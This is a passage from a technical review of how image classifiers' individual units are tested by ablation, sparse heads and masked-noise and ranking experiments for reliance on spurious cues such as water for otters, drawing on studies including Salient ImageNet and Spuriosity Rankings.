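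A unit that averages 0.9 on buses and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8 on the index. For convolutional networks, the index was computed from the average of each feature map, so it describes pooled values even in layers that the network doesn't pool.

Morcos and colleagues set single feature maps to zero throughout an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, and measured the effect on the test loss. Removing selective maps did no more harm than removing unselective ones. In the CIFAR-10 network, more selective maps tended to matter less (a rank correlation of −0.43 between selectivity and importance), mostly because of the early layers. In later layers, selectivity and importance were unrelated. They concluded that studying highly selective units, or the images that maximise them, may be misleading.

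Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that averaging accuracy over all classes hides large losses in individual classes. They removed single units from convolutional layers of AlexNet and ResNet-18. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. A 50-point drop in one of 365 classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points.

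For more than half the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points. Reporting the worst-hit class out of 365 exaggerates the effect of any ablation, so a baseline is essential. Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions instead of units, and accuracy on the worst-hit classes fell by less.

Both groups found that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of its effect on overall accuracy. Zhou and colleagues also found that selectivity is a good predictor of the largest accuracy drop in any one class, which Morcos and colleagues had not measured. The class-level result matters more for interpreting a unit, because a bed detector should help the network recognize bedrooms but not waterfalls.

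Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, extended the test to groups of units. They used a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 scene classes and removed units in its last convolutional layer by setting them to zero. For each class, they ranked the layer's 512 units by how much removing each one lowered accuracy for that class on the training images, then removed groups of them and tested on new images. The four most important units for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The middle column shows accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing gives 50%.

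| Units removed | Ski resort or not | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Across classes, removing a class's 20 most important units lowered its two-way accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing all the other units instead lowered it by only 3.6 points. Units important to many classes also tended to match a nameable concept better than units important to one class or none.

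None of these experiments isolates the pooled layer. AlexNet and VGG-16 have several fully connected layers after their last feature maps, and Morcos and colleagues combined results from many depths. In a ResNet-50, the result of the same experiment on pooled units would partly follow from arithmetic, because removing the units that add most to a logit must lower that logit.

#### Redundancy

Removing one unit can also make a feature look unimportant when several units share it. Suppose the score for "otter" is 1.5 above the next highest, and two water units with identical values each contribute 1.0 to that lead. Removing either unit leaves the prediction unchanged, but removing both changes it. At the pooled layer, computing each unit's contribution $w_{c,k}z_k$ reveals both units, whereas removing them one at a time and counting changed predictions misses them.

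Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided this problem by changing selectivity during training. They added a term to the training loss that either rewarded or penalised the average selectivity index. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, they reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 while lowering accuracy by about 2%. Penalising selectivity in a ResNet-18 on a smaller version of ImageNet raised accuracy by over 2%, and rewarding it lowered accuracy in every network.

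Networks evidently don't need class-selective units to classify well. But the class-level ablations suggest that a network trained without the penalty may still depend on the selective units it has. A network with no units selective for the bedroom class could still have units that detect beds, since the index measures preference for classes, not for objects or textures.

*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), a study of a general-purpose audio model, supports the class-level finding. Silencing 26 neurons that respond to both classical music and jazz affected classification more than silencing randomly chosen neurons did.

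### Heads with few weights

In an ordinary ResNet-50, each class has 2,048 weights, so examining the few largest may miss most of what the classifier uses. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the trained feature maps and replaced the head with one in which most weights are zero. They fitted it with an elastic net, which adds a penalty on the weights $\beta$ to the training loss:

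$$\lambda\left[\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert\beta\rVert_1\right].$$

The second term sums the absolute values of the weights and pushes many of them to exactly zero, and a larger $\lambda$ sets more of them to zero. On ImageNet, about 20 units per class were enough for a fairly accurate head. Wong and colleagues then tested how much of each head's accuracy came from the ten largest weights for each class.

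| Head of a standard ResNet-50 | All units | Ten largest weights only | All other weights only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |

With the ordinary head, either group of weights can produce much of the accuracy, so a list of ten units is a poor description of how the network recognises the class. Ten units explain most of the accuracy when the head is sparse.

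In one test, crowd workers saw five units used for an unnamed class, with their weights and feature visualisations. They then chose which of three photographs the model would score highest for that class. They were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse head and 35.6% with the ordinary one, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Part of the gap is probably due to five units making up a much larger share of the sparse head's evidence.

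Sparse heads also make errors easier to trace. For over 30% of the sparse head's mistakes on ImageNet, setting one unit to zero corrected the prediction. Wong and colleagues fitted the head to standardised values, whose mean is zero, so zero here is probably the unit's average. They also edited photographs to add cues that workers identified from the units. Adding a chain-link fence made the model predict "ballplayer", and adding water made it predict "snorkel". However, these results are for the sparse head, and only some of the edits also changed the ordinary head's prediction.

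A weight's size is an incomplete measure of its importance, because a large weight on a unit that barely varies has little effect. In *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) ranked every weight in several networks by size and by how much removing it reduced accuracy. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by at most about 25%, compared with the 10% expected by chance. The study covers single connections rather than whole units, and removing one connection rarely changes any prediction, so the ranking by accuracy loss may be noisy.

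### Core and spurious units

Ablation shows that the classifier relies on a unit, but it can't confirm that the unit's label is correct. If a unit labelled "snow" also responds to overcast skies, ablating the unit removes its response to both. Testing whether the classifier relies on snow requires changing the snow in an image, or comparing images with and without snow.

*Salient ImageNet*, by Singla and Feizi, is the most extensive attempt to connect pooled units to such tests. They call a visual feature "core" for a class if it is always part of the object, and "spurious" if it tends to appear with the object but isn't part of it. For example, water is spurious for otters, even though it is evidence that an otter may be nearby.

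They studied 232 ImageNet classes, chosen mainly from those that several models found easiest or hardest. For each class, they took the training images that a robust ResNet-50 assigned to it and ranked the pooled units by

$$I_{c,k} = w_{c,k}\,\bar z_{k,c},$$

where $\bar z_{k,c}$ is the unit's mean value on those images. A unit with a mean of 0.8 and a weight of 0.5 scores 0.4 and ranks above one with a mean of 0.3 and a weight of 1.0. The ranking ignores the unit's weights for other classes, so it can select a unit that raises many scores equally and hardly affects which class wins.

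The top five units for each of the 232 classes gave 1,160 pairs of class and unit. Five crowd workers judged each pair from the five images with the highest values, along with heatmaps and feature attacks (images altered to raise the unit's value). They decided whether the unit focused on the main object, a separate object or the background. For 160 pairs, most workers chose a separate object or the background, and Singla and Feizi labelled these pairs spurious. The spurious pairs involved 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five units were spurious. Spurious units were more common in fourth and fifth place than in the top three, so checking more units per class would probably have found more.

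For 95% of these pairs, the heatmaps highlighted the same feature across 65 images, so Singla and Feizi could use the heatmaps as masks on thousands of images that nobody had labelled by hand.

#### Adding noise to the marked regions

The masks made it possible to test other classifiers. For an image $x$ and a mask $m$ with values from 0 to 1, Singla and Feizi computed

$$x' = x + \sigma\,(\epsilon \odot m),$$

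where $\epsilon$ is random noise, $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel, and $\sigma$ sets the strength. They chose noise over black patches because classifiers rarely see black patches in training, so a drop in accuracy might come from the strange input instead of the missing feature. At $\sigma = 0.25$, people can still see what the image shows.

A standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of the images of drakes (male ducks). Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on any of the core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region. This criterion is lenient because it allows the most damaging spurious region to be compared with the least damaging core one. In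 each of the four standard networks in the study, the average drop in accuracy across classes was similar for noise on core and spurious regions.

The drake result is strong evidence that the network uses the surroundings. The water covers more of the picture than the head does, so it receives more noise, but Singla and Feizi found similar trends when they matched the total amount of noise. The result is weaker evidence that the network uses water specifically, because the noise also disturbs reflections, edges and anything else in the region.

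This approach takes its units from a robust network, but its conclusions mostly concern standard networks. Testing a standard network directly confirms that it is sensitive to the marked regions, but not that it has a similar unit. The standard network may also use cues that the robust one lacks. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that the method may miss cues without a location, such as a person's gender, because heatmaps can't isolate them. Finally, a unit can be called spurious only in relation to a particular class. Singla and colleagues found a unit, probably for mountains, that is core for "valley" and "volcano" but spurious for "ski" and "marmot".

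#### A revised noise test

Singla and colleagues extended the labels to all 1,000 classes. Workers judged 630 of the 5,000 pairs to be spurious, in 357 classes. Singla and colleagues also found that the original comparison was flawed because the core and spurious tests used different images and their masks could overlap. The spurious masks were also less reliable. Workers confirmed that the heatmaps stayed on one feature for 86.8% of spurious pairs, compared with 96.5% of core pairs.

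The revised test enlarges the core mask and adds noise either outside it, which gives a core accuracy $a_C$, or inside it, which gives a spurious accuracy $a_S$. A network that resists noise will score high on both, so the researchers divided the gap by its largest possible size:

$$\text{RCS} = \frac{a_C - a_S}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}, \qquad \bar a = \frac{a_C + a_S}{2}.$$

Accuracies of 60% and 40% give a relative core sensitivity (RCS) of 0.2, while accuracies of 90% and 80% give 0.33, although the gap is half as large. Across 42 models, RCS averaged 0.41 for convolutional networks and 0.23 for transformers. Adversarial training lowered the average for ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38, so robust networks, whose units are easier to interpret, seem to rely somewhat more on surroundings.

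Singla and colleagues also used the masks in training. They added noise outside the core regions of some images and penalised sensitivity to those areas, which raised core accuracy from 52.0% to 63.9% without lowering ordinary accuracy. But the test adds the same kind of noise as the training, so the network may partly have learned to ignore noisy backgrounds rather than backgrounds in general.

### Ranking real photographs by their spurious cues

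Comparing unaltered photographs avoids the problems of noise. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, ranked the images in each class by how strongly they activated the class's spurious units. If $S_c$ is the set of these units, and $\mu_{k,c}$ and $\sigma_{k,c}$ are the mean and standard deviation of unit $k$ on images of class $c$, an image's score is

$$\frac{1}{|S_c|}\sum_{k \in S_c} \frac{z_k(x) - \mu_{k,c}}{\sigma_{k,c}}.$$

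Wang and colleagues compared accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation images in each of the 357 classes with a spurious unit. For otters, the highest-ranked images show plenty of water and the lowest-ranked show otters on land. All 89 models they tested did worse on the lowest-ranked images, typically by 10 to 30 percentage points.

The gaps in different classes were also similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. This partly answers the objection to using a robust network, because a ranking based on its units predicts where many other networks perform poorly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the training data influence these biases far more than the training method does. Alternatively, photographs of otters on land may be unusual in other ways, such as pose or lighting, that make them difficult for all the models.

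The ranking test and the noise test also give conflicting results for CLIP. In the noise test, CLIP transformers that classify images by comparing them with class names had the lowest core sensitivity of all the models. In the ranking test, CLIP did better on images without the usual cues than its accuracy on the other images would predict. At least one of the tests must therefore depend on something besides reliance on spurious features.

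In 15.7% of classes, the models did worse when the cue was present. Accuracy on "car wheel" was 54.2 points lower on the highest-ranked photographs, which often show an entire car and so contain evidence for another class. Of the spurious features, 63.8% were core for some other class, so deleting every unit labelled spurious would be a poor remedy. Wang and colleagues instead retrained only the head, using the 100 lowest-ranked training images in each class. The accuracy gap fell below 5 points, while overall accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on randomly chosen images did not close the gap.

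### When the cue alone triggers the class

A spurious cue does the most harm when it produces the prediction without the object. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Spurious Features Everywhere* that the noise test can't show that this happens, and they searched for photographs that show the cue without the object. They began with the contributions $w_{c,k}z_k$ on a class's training images and used principal component analysis to find combinations of units that vary together. Each component adds $\alpha_l(x)$ to the class's logit, which equals the sum of these amounts plus a constant. One component for "hummingbird" responded to red bird feeders, which appear in about 15% of the class's training images.

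A researcher reviewed ten components for each class, which took about 13 hours for all of ImageNet, and a second person checked the ones marked spurious. They agreed on 322 spurious components in 233 classes. Neuhaus and colleagues then used these components to find web photographs that contained the spurious cue but not the class object. Four ImageNet classifiers labelled pictures of feeders without hummingbirds, some of which showed bees, as "hummingbird". This is more direct evidence of reliance than a heatmap or noise can provide. It shows that a feeder can be enough to produce the label, but not how often it is, because the search favoured images that strongly activated the component.

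The same decomposition suggests a repair that needs no retraining. It removes a spurious component's contribution whenever that contribution is positive:

$$y_c' = y_c - \sum_{l \in \text{spurious}} \max(\alpha_l(x),\, 0).$$

Neuhaus and colleagues report that this made the network rely less on the cues, with a negligible effect on test accuracy, and that it also worked on other networks after they matched the components.

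Background cues can matter more when the object is small. *Corner Cases* (2025), a study of object size and position, placed a stick insect 56 pixels wide in the centre of an outdoor scene. A pretrained ResNet-50 predicted "whiptail", a lizard often photographed in similar surroundings, and a Grad-CAM heatmap suggested that the network was using the background. The insect covers only about three of the 49 cells in the final grid, so the pooled values mostly reflect the surroundings.

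#### Automating the audit

In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) replace the workers with a model such as CLIP. Their method crops a unit's top images to the relevant region, converts the crops into vectors and averages them. It then compares the average with lists of concepts that the user considers valid or spurious for the task. A unit that matches neither list counts as unexpected. Separate relevance scores measure how much each unit contributes to a prediction, so an auditor can look first at influential units that match spurious concepts.

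This method makes it practical to examine every unit in a standard network instead of five per class in a robust one. But it labels units from their top images, so it could label a unit "snorkel" even if the classifier relies on the blue water.
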